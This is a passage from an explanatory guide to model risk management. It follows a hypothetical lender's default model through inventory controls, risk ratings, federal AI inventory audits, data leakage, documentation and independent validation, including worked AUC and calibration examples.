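The firm can make a model's release depend on its inventory entry, rather than relying on reminders that staff may put off for more urgent work. When a data scientist tries to release version 3.3 of the default model, the release software looks up the model's inventory entry, CR-014, and checks that the approval covers that version and that the model isn't overdue for review. If either check fails, the software stops the release. If both pass, it records the new version number and date in the inventory, so people have less to forget or mistype.

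The firm needs a way to approve models in an emergency, or staff will bypass the approval process. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided that the bank tells those affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The release software could therefore allow a temporary pass that expires after, say, 30 days.

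A spreadsheet never goes through the release software, and neither does a service bought by the marketing department. The lender can place similar checks at points these tools do go through, for example by requiring an inventory number before the finance department pays an AI supplier or the data team grants access to customer records. A new use of an old model needs a different check, such as a review of access logs, because nothing is released. The logs for the default score would have shown the collections team reading it every morning.

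### What auditors have found in federal inventories

The best public evidence on incomplete inventories comes from the US federal government. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require most agencies to publish an annual list of their AI "use cases", the specific situations in which they develop, buy or use AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has checked several of the lists.

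GAO's first large review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had left gaps or made errors, such as omitting a use's lifecycle stage, and two had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

Those auditors mostly checked entries for tools that agencies already knew about. A later GAO review, *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), describes a tool that was missing altogether. The Small Business Administration adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. From 2021 to 2023 the agency believed it had no AI uses to report, because it had not asked anyone outside the office of its chief information officer. Fraud prevention in a loan programme is a high-stakes use of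 machine learning, and a survey of the other departments would probably have found the system.

In 2024 the agency introduced a central form for reporting AI and had an internal list of 21 uses, but didn't publish the list. Its officials could not tell GAO why. The agency had kept no record of the main decisions or procedures, and the staff responsible for the inventory had left. It published its first inventory in March 2026. Like a model, an inventory evidently needs an owner and a deputy.

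The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that combines the agencies' lists, published the 2025 inventory in April 2026. It contained 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ because sources use different totals for that year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which makes the increase 69%.

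Part of the growth was only a change in what agencies reported. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 after it started to include research and development. Its spokeswoman attributed the increase to new reporting requirements and feedback on the previous list, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Those 407 extra entries account for more than a quarter of the government's increase from the higher 2024 total. A company whose inventory doubles should likewise find out whether it has more models or has found more of the ones it already had before reporting the figure to its board.

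The entries for the riskiest uses remain incomplete. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact" in 2025, which obliges them to report on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington research institute Brookings, found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Some agencies also gave their uses no permanent ID, so researchers had to match entries by agency and name to track them from year to year.

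A missing document doesn't prove that nobody did the work. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (September 2026) reported that IRS staff told inspectors they had checked the quality of the data behind the agency's AI uses. But four of the five uses the inspectors examined had no testing documents. A new validator would have to repeat those checks or take them on trust.

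EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory but found the required information in the January 2026 version. It also notes that the entries contain little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. Completing every field is of limited value if none of them covers performance.

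The public list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Defense officials counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. None of these reviews gives the number of AI tools that agencies use but have never listed anywhere. The Small Business Administration's fraud system shows that such tools exist, but it is only one case.

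### Unregistered AI tools

Employees can now start using a chatbot in minutes without signing a contract or writing code, so most of the searches described above would miss such use. Asking staff may reveal it, but only if they are willing to admit it.

Banning unlisted tools may lead staff to hide them more carefully. A firm will probably learn more from an amnesty, in which staff report what they use and have a month to register it or switch to an approved alternative.

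A firm that has approved a chatbot still has to decide what to record in its inventory. An OMB official said at a FedScoop conference that more than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. No agency could keep a separate entry for everything 10,000 people ask. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let agencies report off-the-shelf AI in a consolidated form but still required them to report every high-impact use individually.

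The example lender can copy that arrangement. One entry would cover the chatbot that staff use for emails and meeting notes. The summariser for loan officers would need its own entry even if it ran on the same chatbot, because a bad summary can lead the lender to refuse somebody a loan.

### How a risk rating works

The Federal Reserve and OCC divide a model's risk into *inherent risk*, which comes from the model itself, and *materiality*, which comes from its place in the business. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (what kind of decision the output supports). A simple model that decides every loan may therefore deserve much more attention than a complicated one that nobody relies on.

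The PRA uses similar categories, which it calls complexity and materiality. It describes materiality mostly in terms of the firm's own size, solvency and financial performance. OSFI also mentions effects on customers and the model's level of autonomy. Revenue at stake would be a poor measure of the risk from a hospital's triage model, so deployers outside finance should follow OSFI and score harm to people directly.

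The lender could score its default model from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on five factors:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 1 | A regression with a dozen variables |
| Input data | 2 | Relies on an outside credit-bureau file |
| Assumptions | 2 | Treats future borrowers as similar to past ones |
| Exposure | 3 | Influences $960 million of lending a year |
| Purpose and effect on people | 3 | Helps decide who gets a loan |

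The average score is 2.2. If the lender divides the range from 1 to 3 into equal thirds, scores between 1.67 and 2.33 are "medium", so its most consequential model is rated medium. The low score for complexity has partly offset the high score for exposure, even though using a simple formula doesn't reduce the $960 million exposure.

It is better to rate the two halves separately, taking the highest score in each, and then combine them in a grid:

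| | Low materiality | Medium materiality | High materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low inherent risk** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Medium inherent risk** | Low | Medium | High |
| **High inherent risk** | Medium | High | High |

The default model has medium inherent risk (its highest score is 2) and high materiality (3), so its rating is high.

Averaging understates risk more when only one factor is severe. Suppose the lender has a small tool that freezes accounts after suspicious payments. It is simple, uses clean data, makes few assumptions and affects only 200 customers a year, so it scores 1 on four factors. But a wrongly frozen account can leave somebody unable to pay the rent, so it scores 3 for its effect on people. Its average is 1.4, a low rating, whereas the grid rates it medium, which the lender could reasonably raise to high.

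Taking the highest score has a drawback too, because it can rate too many models high. If each of the five factors had a 20% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, about 67% of models would have at least one 3 (1 − 0.8⁵). Rating all of them high would no longer help the firm decide where to send its validators. The grid reduces this effect, and a firm can reduce it further by reserving automatic high ratings for a few kinds of harm that it could not easily reverse.

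The Federal Reserve and OCC say that for models a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to identify them and watch for conditions that would make them material. For example, a lender might use a rough scorecard for a trial of boat loans worth $2 million a year and decide in advance to rate the scorecard again if lending passes $20 million. Without a set threshold, the trial could grow for years while the scorecard kept its original rating.

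### Why owners prefer a low rating

A high rating might require a model's owner to undergo a 15-day review every year and get a place on the committee's crowded agenda, while a low one might require only a short self-assessment. The owner therefore has a reason to understate the model's risk, despite having the best information about it. The owner usually supplies the facts behind the rating, and the PRA makes the owner accountable for getting it right.

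The PRA calls for every rating to be independently reassessed during validation, including the accuracy of the information behind it. OSFI allows a provisional rating that the reviewer or approver later confirms. Neither safeguard works for a model whose low rating exempts it from review, so someone other than the owners should check a random sample of low-rated models each year.

The federal inventories show how risk labels can change when they carry obligations. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the uses that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses moved into the riskier category. FedScoop reported another 110 cases in which agencies recorded that a use was presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided it was not.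 Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. Around that deadline, several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone manipulated the ratings. The definition of the riskier category had also changed. In 2024 it included AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while in 2025 the AI had to be the "principal basis" for it. More than half of the downgrades relied on the new wording. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The lender's model would clearly meet that test, but its owner could argue at length about whether a score is the "principal basis" for a decision that a loan officer signs.

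The rating should also reflect a model's risk before controls, even when owners argue, perhaps correctly, that good controls reduce the risk that remains. If monthly monitoring lowered the default model's rating to medium, and medium-rated models needed monitoring only once a year, the lender would remove the control that had justified the lower rating. OSFI avoids this problem by basing oversight on inherent risk and reporting the remaining risk separately.

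### Risk that builds up across models

Sharing a credit-bureau file can make models much more likely to fail together. As a rough illustration, suppose three of the lender's models each have a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three models fail in the same year is 0.0125% (0.05³). But if all three use the same file, and there is a 2% chance that an error in it disables them together that year, the chance of a joint failure is at least 2%, or 160 times as high.

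When models are chained, so that the output of one is the input of the next, changing one model can affect those after it. Suppose the lender's fraud model screens applications before the default model scores them. The fraud team releases a stricter version that blocks many more people with short credit histories. The default model now receives a different mix of applicants from the one its developers tested, although nobody has changed it. If a pricing model then uses the default score to set interest rates, the change in fraud detection will affect what honest borrowers pay.

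The dependencies field shows these connections, so the lender can list every data source and model, draw an arrow from each one to whatever uses it, and count how many models and how much lending depend on it, directly or indirectly. The PRA expects a firm-wide inventory for this reason, even if each business line keeps its own. The lending department's list would show the fraud and default models, and the finance department's would show the loss forecast, but neither would show the whole chain.

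The lender could also rate each model at least as high as the highest-rated model that uses its output. For example, errors in a small model that estimates missing incomes affect who gets a loan if the default model uses those estimates. This rule will raise the ratings of some models that contribute very little. An owner who wants an exception can test how much the downstream results change when the small model is wrong.

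### What the PRA told banks about AI ratings

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI and machine learning with 21 firms in two meetings for chief risk officers (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose inventories contradicted their own policies. In the PRA's example, every AI model should have been rated at least medium for complexity under the policy, but the inventory listed AI models as low. The PRA mentioned "instances" without giving a count, so the slides don't show how common the problem was.

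A firm could find such contradictions with a simple search for models that use machine learning but have a low complexity rating. The search works only if the inventory records each model's technique consistently. OSFI's list includes a description of the model's key features but no separate field for technique, so the lender should add one.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also warned that a technique can create a large combined risk even if it looks unimportant in each place a bank uses it. If a bank uses the same machine-learning method in eight countries, with a modest portfolio in each, every local team might correctly rate its own model low, but a weakness in the method would affect all eight portfolios. The regulator cited this risk in arguing for stronger challenge to how firms assign ratings.

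Explanation tools are a doubtful reason to lower a model's risk rating. Explainability is one factor in a model's complexity under SS1/23, so an owner might argue that a neural network is less complex because software can show which inputs influenced each score. The PRA told the firms that popular tools of this kind assume that the inputs are unrelated, or at least uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real data. Income and home value, for instance, tend to rise together. When inputs are correlated, the tools can rank them in the wrong order. The PRA compared several methods and found that their rankings conflicted.

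The PRA advised firms to set their *risk appetite*, the level and types of model risk the board will accept, before they deploy AI models. It also suggested using that appetite to set the triggers for a new validation. For the lender, the board might decide that no high-rated model may be more than 30 days overdue for review, and that no more than half of new lending may depend on a machine-learning model without a tested fallback. If the board sets these limits after deployment, it will be tempted to choose figures that the existing models already meet.

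## The evidence a data science team prepares before review

Developers have to collect most of the evidence for a model while they are building it. Six months later, few will remember which version of a file they used or what result they expected from a test.

### Stating the purpose

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies expect development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The PRA also wants design objectives, meaning measurable targets that suit the purpose. For a model that ranks people, the target would concern discriminatory power. The example lender's statement for its default model might read:

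| Part | Lender's wording |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | Whether to approve an application for a consumer loan |
| Population | Individuals applying for new loans of up to $20,000 |
| Permitted use | Ranking applicants by their risk of default within 12 months of the loan |
| Excluded uses | Forecasting losses, because the developers tested only the ranking; scoring small businesses, because the data contain none; sorting overdue accounts, because the model ignores payments since the loan began |
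| Performance target | In the test, the riskiest tenth of loans contains at least 25% of the defaults |

An exclusion is more useful when the team gives a reason for it, because anyone proposing a new use can then see what they would have to test first.

Developers should set the performance target before they see any results. For machine-learning models, OSFI also expects owners to consider at this stage how explainable the model needs to be and whether it could produce biased outcomes.

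### Choosing what to predict

The *target variable* is the outcome a model learns to predict. Organisations often have no record of the outcome they want to predict, so developers use a stand-in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) how much harm a reasonable-looking stand-in can do.

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm in this study used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, without using race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

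Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed this problem.

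The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated riskiest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

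Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. By the study's best-known estimate, removing the health gap between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of those who automatically qualified even more, from 17.7% to 46.5%. But that estimate comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

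The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Organisations shouldn't rely on the people who use a score to compensate for a badly chosen target.

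The number of chronic conditions is a stand-in too, since it counts only diagnosed conditions. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, which makes the finding more convincing. Comparing targets can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the same three kinds of target using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

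The lender could make a similar mistake if it counted a loan as bad only when the collections team gave up on it. The team might give up sooner on small debts, which cost more to chase than they bring in, and the model would then overstate the risk of lending to people with small loans. So the developers should list the targets they considered and which borrowers each one might misrepresent.

### Where the data came from

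*Data lineage* is the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it before it reached the model. OSFI expects institutions to document it, and to have controls over how they clean data and use synthetic data or proxies. Suppose applicants type their annual income into a form, the loan system divides it by 12, and a script fills gaps with the median. If some applicants entered their monthly income by mistake, the model will treat them as very poor. A validator with a record of these three steps will know where to look for the error.

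The record should also show how many rows the developers removed at each step and why. Suppose the lender made 120,000 loans in 2023 and the developers dropped 2,400 because they could not match them to a credit-bureau file. At the usual 5% default rate, the dropped loans would include 120 defaults. If they include 288 (12%), the developers have removed an unusually risky group from the data.

The 40% of applicants whom the lender rejects leave a larger gap in the data, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model has to score every applicant but can be trained only on those who got loans. If data don't represent the people a model will score, the PRA expects the firm to assess the effect, reflect it in the risk rating and tell users. The lender could also approve a few hundred randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, accepting extra defaults to find out how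 many would repay.

### Splitting the data by time

Developers hold back part of their data to test the model on cases that were not used to train it. For a lending model, a random split puts loans from the same months in both parts, so the training data already reflects the economic conditions of the test period. Training on older loans and testing on newer ones is better, because the lender will use the model on future applicants. Bankers call this *out-of-time* testing.

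The lender needs a gap between the training period and the test period because it takes 12 months to learn whether a loan has defaulted. It could train the model on loans made in 2023 and test it on the 40,000 loans made from January to April 2025. On 1 January 2025 the lender would have known the outcome of almost every 2023 loan but not of most 2024 loans. If the training data included loans from December 2024, and many borrowers lost their jobs in spring 2025, the model would learn from the same layoffs that caused defaults among the test loans.

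The gap makes the training data older, which matters because the lender changed its collections policy in 2024, when many of the 2023 loans were less than 12 months old. The developers should check whether the default rate jumped after the change. After the test, they can retrain the model with the 2024 loans included, but they should tell the validator that the test results are for the earlier version.

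### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model's training or test data contain information that would not exist when the decision is made. Suppose the lender's developers match past loans to the credit bureau's latest file instead of the file as it stood on the day of each application. The number of recent missed payments, one of the variables, would then include missed payments on the loan whose default the model is supposed to predict.

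The test results would look very good. If 5% of the 40,000 test loans defaulted, the tenth of loans the model rated riskiest might contain 1,700 of the 2,000 defaults, or 85%. When the developers switch to the file from the application date, that number might fall to 600, or 30%. This would still meet the lender's target, but the model would be much weaker than the developers had thought.

Splitting the data by time would not reveal this error, because both the training and test data came from the wrong file. Developers have to check when the lender first knew the value of each variable. They can also compare the training data with the values the live system recorded when it scored the same people.

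Leakage can also happen when developers prepare the data. If they fill in missing incomes with a median calculated from all the loans, the training data will contain a little information from the test data. The effect of one median is probably tiny, but choosing the best 12 variables out of 500 using all the data can inflate the results considerably. Borrowers who appear in both the training and test data are another source of leakage.

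These mistakes are common even among scientists. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

Those totals do not show how common leakage is, because many of the reviews do not give the number of papers they examined. The 20 reviews that do give it covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. That share is probably too high for research in general, since the list includes only reviews that found errors. Nobody has a comparable count for company models. A company eventually finds out how its model performs on real cases, but it has fewer outsiders checking its work beforehand.

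### Comparing the model with a simple one

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined prominent studies of civil war prediction, which had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better. A large advantage over a simple model may therefore be a sign of an error.

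The PRA expects developers to compare a model with *challenger models*, meaning alternative versions or methods, where practicable. Suppose the lender's developers try a model made of several hundred decision trees alongside their regression. The tenth of test loans that the trees rank as riskiest contains 620 defaults, while the tenth that the regression ranks as riskiest contains 600. The trees catch 150 defaults that the regression misses, and miss 130 that it catches. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 150 + 130, or about 17, so a gain of 20 could easily be due to chance. The developers would be right to keep the regression, which is easier to explain and check.

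The team should also report how well the credit bureau's score predicts defaults on its own. If the score catches 590 defaults, the lender has to decide whether catching ten more is worth the cost of maintaining a model.

### Repeatable training and automated tests

A validator should be able to run the developers' code on the same data and get the same model. This requires a frozen copy of the data, the exact versions of the code and its libraries, every setting, and the random seed (a number that fixes any random choices the program makes). The developers can check this before review by asking a colleague to train the model on a clean computer without their help.

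For methods that depend heavily on random choices, such as neural networks, the team should train the model with, say, ten different seeds and report the range of results. If the number of defaults caught varies from 560 to 640, reporting only the best run will mislead reviewers.

Repeatability doesn't prove that a model is right, because a program with data leakage will reproduce its inflated results exactly. Princeton University's page therefore argues for a stricter definition of reproducibility, under which a result also counts as irreproducible if bugs or other errors in the analysis change the finding.

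Automated tests catch some of these mistakes each time somebody changes the data or the code. One test could stop the training run if any credit-bureau file is dated later than the application, which would have caught the lender's leak. Another could send 1,000 past applications through both the training code and the live system and report any that get different scores.

Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published an early checklist, the ML Test Score, in 2017. It contained 28 tests, divided among data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team got half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the four section totals, so a team could not make up for untested data with thorough infrastructure tests.

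### What the documents contain

Two common documentation formats come from AI research. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for datasets, inspired by the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet explains why and how the data were collected, what they contain and what they are suitable for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which briefly summarise a model's intended uses, limitations and performance, including its performance for different groups of people.

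A model card is a good introduction for users and committee members, but it rarely contains enough detail to rebuild the model. The PRA wants documentation that would let a qualified outsider replicate the model's parameters and results. OSFI's standards cover how to set up and run the model, its data, assumptions, methodology and limitations, and the developers' tests. OSFI also wants institutions to record which experts contributed judgment and how it affected the output. For example, if an underwriter persuaded the lender's developers to limit the influence of income, the validator needs to know so they can run the model without the limit.

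The lender's validator would need:

- the statement of purpose, including the date on which the team set the performance target
- the frozen data, with their lineage and the number of rows removed at each step
- the code, library versions, settings and random seed
- the final coefficients and test results, for comparison with the validator's own run
- the alternatives that the team tried and rejected, including other targets
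- known limitations and a proposed list of measures to monitor after release

The record of rejected alternatives, which is easy to leave out, helps the validator judge the result. If a team tried 200 versions of a model and reported the one that scored best on the test data, that score probably benefited from luck, and the validator can't allow for that without knowing about the other 199.

### Whether documentation is only for show

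Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, found that the quality and depth of documentation differed widely within one multinational, which had more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The differences depended on each team's expertise and resources and on how important or risky the team considered the model. Some teams measured fairness and others looked only at performance. The study relied on interviews and documents, without access to the code, and does not report what share of the documents were incomplete.

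Many data scientists complain, often rightly, that they write documents only to satisfy a reviewer or regulator. A team can fill in a 40-page template after finishing the model without changing the model at all, and a language model can now do much of the writing. Reading such a document might not reveal a serious mistake. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have found the errors in the civil war studies by reading the papers alone.

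This is a reason for documents to make claims that somebody can check. Kapoor and Narayanan propose "model info sheets", in which researchers must justify in detail why their results are free of leakage. To explain honestly why every variable was available at the moment of decision, the lender's developers would have had to check the date of the credit-bureau file, and they might have found the error before the validator saw the model.

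Documentation also matters after the developers have left or forgotten the details. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now cover it in only two sentences, which mention continuity of operations and tracking recommendations. The Society of Actuaries (2016) quotes a passage from the agencies' 2011 guidance, in which they asked for enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works.

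Teams can reduce the work and prevent copying errors by having the training program write the tables of results, row counts and software versions. People still have to write the parts that require judgment, such as why they chose the target and where the model might fail. OSFI lets the amount of documentation depend on the model's risk rating, so the lender's default model should have the full set, while a page may be enough for the boat-loan scorecard.

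## Independent validation, step by step

On 27 July 2026 the developers of the example lender's default model hand over version 3.2, with its code, frozen data and documents. The validator has 15 working days to find out whether the model works and suits its purpose. A reasonable plan would be:

| Step | What the validator does | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Fixes the version, use, tests and pass marks | 1 |
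| Rebuild the result | Retrains the model and checks the system that will run it | 3 |
| Question the design | Examines the target, data, variables and assumptions | 3 |
| Test outcomes | Compares predictions with what borrowers did | 4 |
| Test limits | Looks for inputs and conditions that make the model fail | 2 |
| Write findings | Reports faults and recommends a decision | 2 |

### Setting the scope

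The validator first writes down the scope of the review, which here is the use of version 3.2 to rank individuals applying for loans of up to $20,000. The scope should also list the tests and their pass marks, which the validator sets before seeing any results.

The PRA expects the review to cover the inputs, the calculations and the reports that reach users. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), which surveys methods developed since the 2011 American guidance, suggests that validation of a low-risk model may emphasise basic outcome analysis and periodic monitoring. The lender rates its default model high-risk, so the validator runs the full set of tests.

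OSFI lists new data sources and changes to data definitions among the events that should prompt a review. If the credit bureau began to count a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30, the lender would need to test the model again even though nobody had changed its code.

### Rebuilding the result

The validator runs the developers' code on the frozen data. A regression's coefficients should match the developers' to several decimal places, while a neural network's results should fall within the range they reported for different random seeds. A match shows that the file is complete, but rerunning the same code will repeat any errors in it.

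The validator therefore also rebuilds the scoring formula from the development document alone and runs 1,000 past applications through both the rebuilt version and a test copy of the live system. Suppose the two disagree on 30 applications, all from people who left "years in current job" blank. According to the document, the model fills such gaps with the median, which is five years. The live system fills them with zero, so these applicants appear to have just changed jobs. At 3% of applications, the mistake would affect 6,000 people a year.

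Even if all 1,000 scores matched, a rarer mistake could remain. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That is 0.3% here, or 600 applications a year. Validators can also add cases that are likely to reveal errors, such as joint applications and loans of exactly $20,000.

The underwriters' screen needs checking too. If version 3.2 produces scores on a new scale but the screen still applies the old cut-off, some decisions will be wrong even though the scores are correct.

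### Questioning the design

A model can pass its tests and still be poorly designed, so validators assess its *conceptual soundness*. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, this includes the main modelling choices, assumptions, human judgments and selection of data.

The lender's target is default within 12 months, but many of its loans run for three years. A borrower who pays for 13 months and then stops counts as good. If half of all defaults come after the first year, the validator should use older loans to check whether people who default late resemble those who default early. If they don't, the model ranks applicants by their risk of early default when the lender needs their risk over the whole loan.

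Each coefficient should have a sign that somebody can explain. More missed payments should mean more risk, and a higher income should usually mean less. If the model treats higher incomes as riskier, income may overlap with another variable, such as home value, and the regression may have divided their joint effect strangely. The validator can refit the model without home value and see whether the sign changes. Alternatively, some applicants may exaggerate their incomes and then default. The coefficient would then describe the data fairly well, but the model would penalise people who really do earn a lot, so the lender should verify incomes instead.

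The developers also followed an underwriter's advice to limit the influence of income in the model. The validator runs the model with and without the limit. If the results barely change, the limit does little harm. The file should still record the underwriter's reasons, because the PRA wants reviewers to check that people reached such judgments systematically.

### When theory gives little help

The lender's developers kept their regression. If they had instead chosen the several hundred decision trees they also tried, there would have been no coefficients to read and no economic theory for predicting what the trees should look like. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that in such cases interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating theory.

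One interpretability measure is to shuffle the values of a single variable among the applicants and see how much worse the model performs. If shuffling missed payments makes it much worse, the model relies on them heavily, as one would hope. If shuffling the time of day at which people applied has almost as large an effect, the validator should investigate, because application time might be a real sign of financial distress or might only reflect one branch entering its applications in batches.

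The validator can also take one applicant, change one input at a time and plot the predicted risk. The risk should rise with the number of missed payments. If it dips between three and four, perhaps because the data contain few such borrowers, the developers can retrain the trees with a constraint that prevents the dip.

The correlated inputs that the PRA warned banks about also cause problems for these measures. Shuffling income separately from home value creates applicants who earn $20,000 and live in $2 million houses, and the model's response to them means little. Shuffling related variables together avoids this. A chart can show which inputs the model uses, but the validator still needs knowledge of lending to argue whether it should use them.

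Comparing the trees with the regression is often more informative. The validator picks out the 100 applicants on whom the two models disagree most and reads their files with an underwriter. They may find that the trees correctly ignore a high income when an applicant has six new credit cards, or that the trees rate retired teachers as high-risk because three of the 12 in the training data defaulted.

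Sensitivity tests are the last of the checks that stand in for theory. If adding $50 to somebody's monthly income doubles their predicted risk, the model has probably learned noise, however well it did in other tests. These checks don't explain a complex model as fully as coefficients explain a regression, so a validator should look for a clear gain in performance to justify the lost transparency.

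### Testing the ranking

To test outcomes, the validator needs loans that the developers didn't use. The lender made 10,000 loans in June 2025, and 520 of those borrowers defaulted within a year.

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. For example, if two defaulters have predicted risks of 9% and 4%, and three people who repaid have predicted risks of 2%, 3% and 6%, there are six pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter. The model ranks five pairs correctly and one wrongly (4% against 6%), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

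The June loans form about 4.9 million such pairs (520 × 9,480). If the model orders 72% of them correctly, its AUC is 0.72. With 520 defaults, the standard error is about 0.013, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.695 to 0.745. A rise from 0.72 to 0.73 on data like these is probably due to chance.

The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. It is easier to tell a bankrupt applicant from a wealthy one than to rank two middling ones, and the June sample contains few bankrupt applicants because an earlier version of the model had already rejected them. This also makes it unfair to compare the two versions on these loans, because the earlier version's AUC excludes most of the risky applicants it identified.

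### Testing the probabilities

AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a model with a good AUC can still predict far too few defaults. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates, therefore needs its own test.

For the June loans, the model's probabilities add up to 400 defaults. The actual number was 520. If the predictions were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of the total would be

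√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20.

Using each borrower's own probability instead of the 4% average makes the standard deviation slightly smaller. The gap of 120 is about six standard deviations, far more than chance would produce under those assumptions.

Over a year's 120,000 loans, the same gap of 1.2 percentage points means 1,440 more defaults than predicted. If the lender loses $4,000 on each, that comes to about $5.8 million a year. Better calibration would let the lender budget for those losses or charge more, but would not by itself prevent them, because a lender that always approves the safest 60% of applicants would still make the same loans.

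The situation is different if the lender approves everyone on whom it expects to make money. Suppose it earns $500 on each repaid loan. It then breaks even at a default probability of 11.1%, where the expected loss and expected gain are both $444. An applicant whom the model puts at 9% looks profitable, but if true risks are about 1.3 times the model's estimates, the lender loses money on such applicants on average.

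The validator next sorts the loans by predicted risk and looks for where the gap arises:

| Loans by predicted risk (2,000 in each group) | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 20 | 24 | 1.20 |
| Second | 40 | 55 | 1.38 |
| Third | 60 | 80 | 1.33 |
| Fourth | 92 | 117 | 1.27 |
| Riskiest fifth | 188 | 244 | 1.30 |

The shortfall is similar in all five groups, so one adjustment would remove most of it. A logistic regression calculates the logarithm of each applicant's odds of default, and adding about 0.28 to each figure brings the predicted total to 520 without changing the applicants' ranking. If the model had been accurate for four groups and badly wrong about the fifth, the developers would have had to rebuild part of it.

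Researchers are also working on ways to assess the two properties separately after release. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a "level-invariant" method for monitoring deployed risk models, meaning that the overall level of defaults doesn't affect it. A lender using such a method would still need a separate calibration check.

### When borrowers default together

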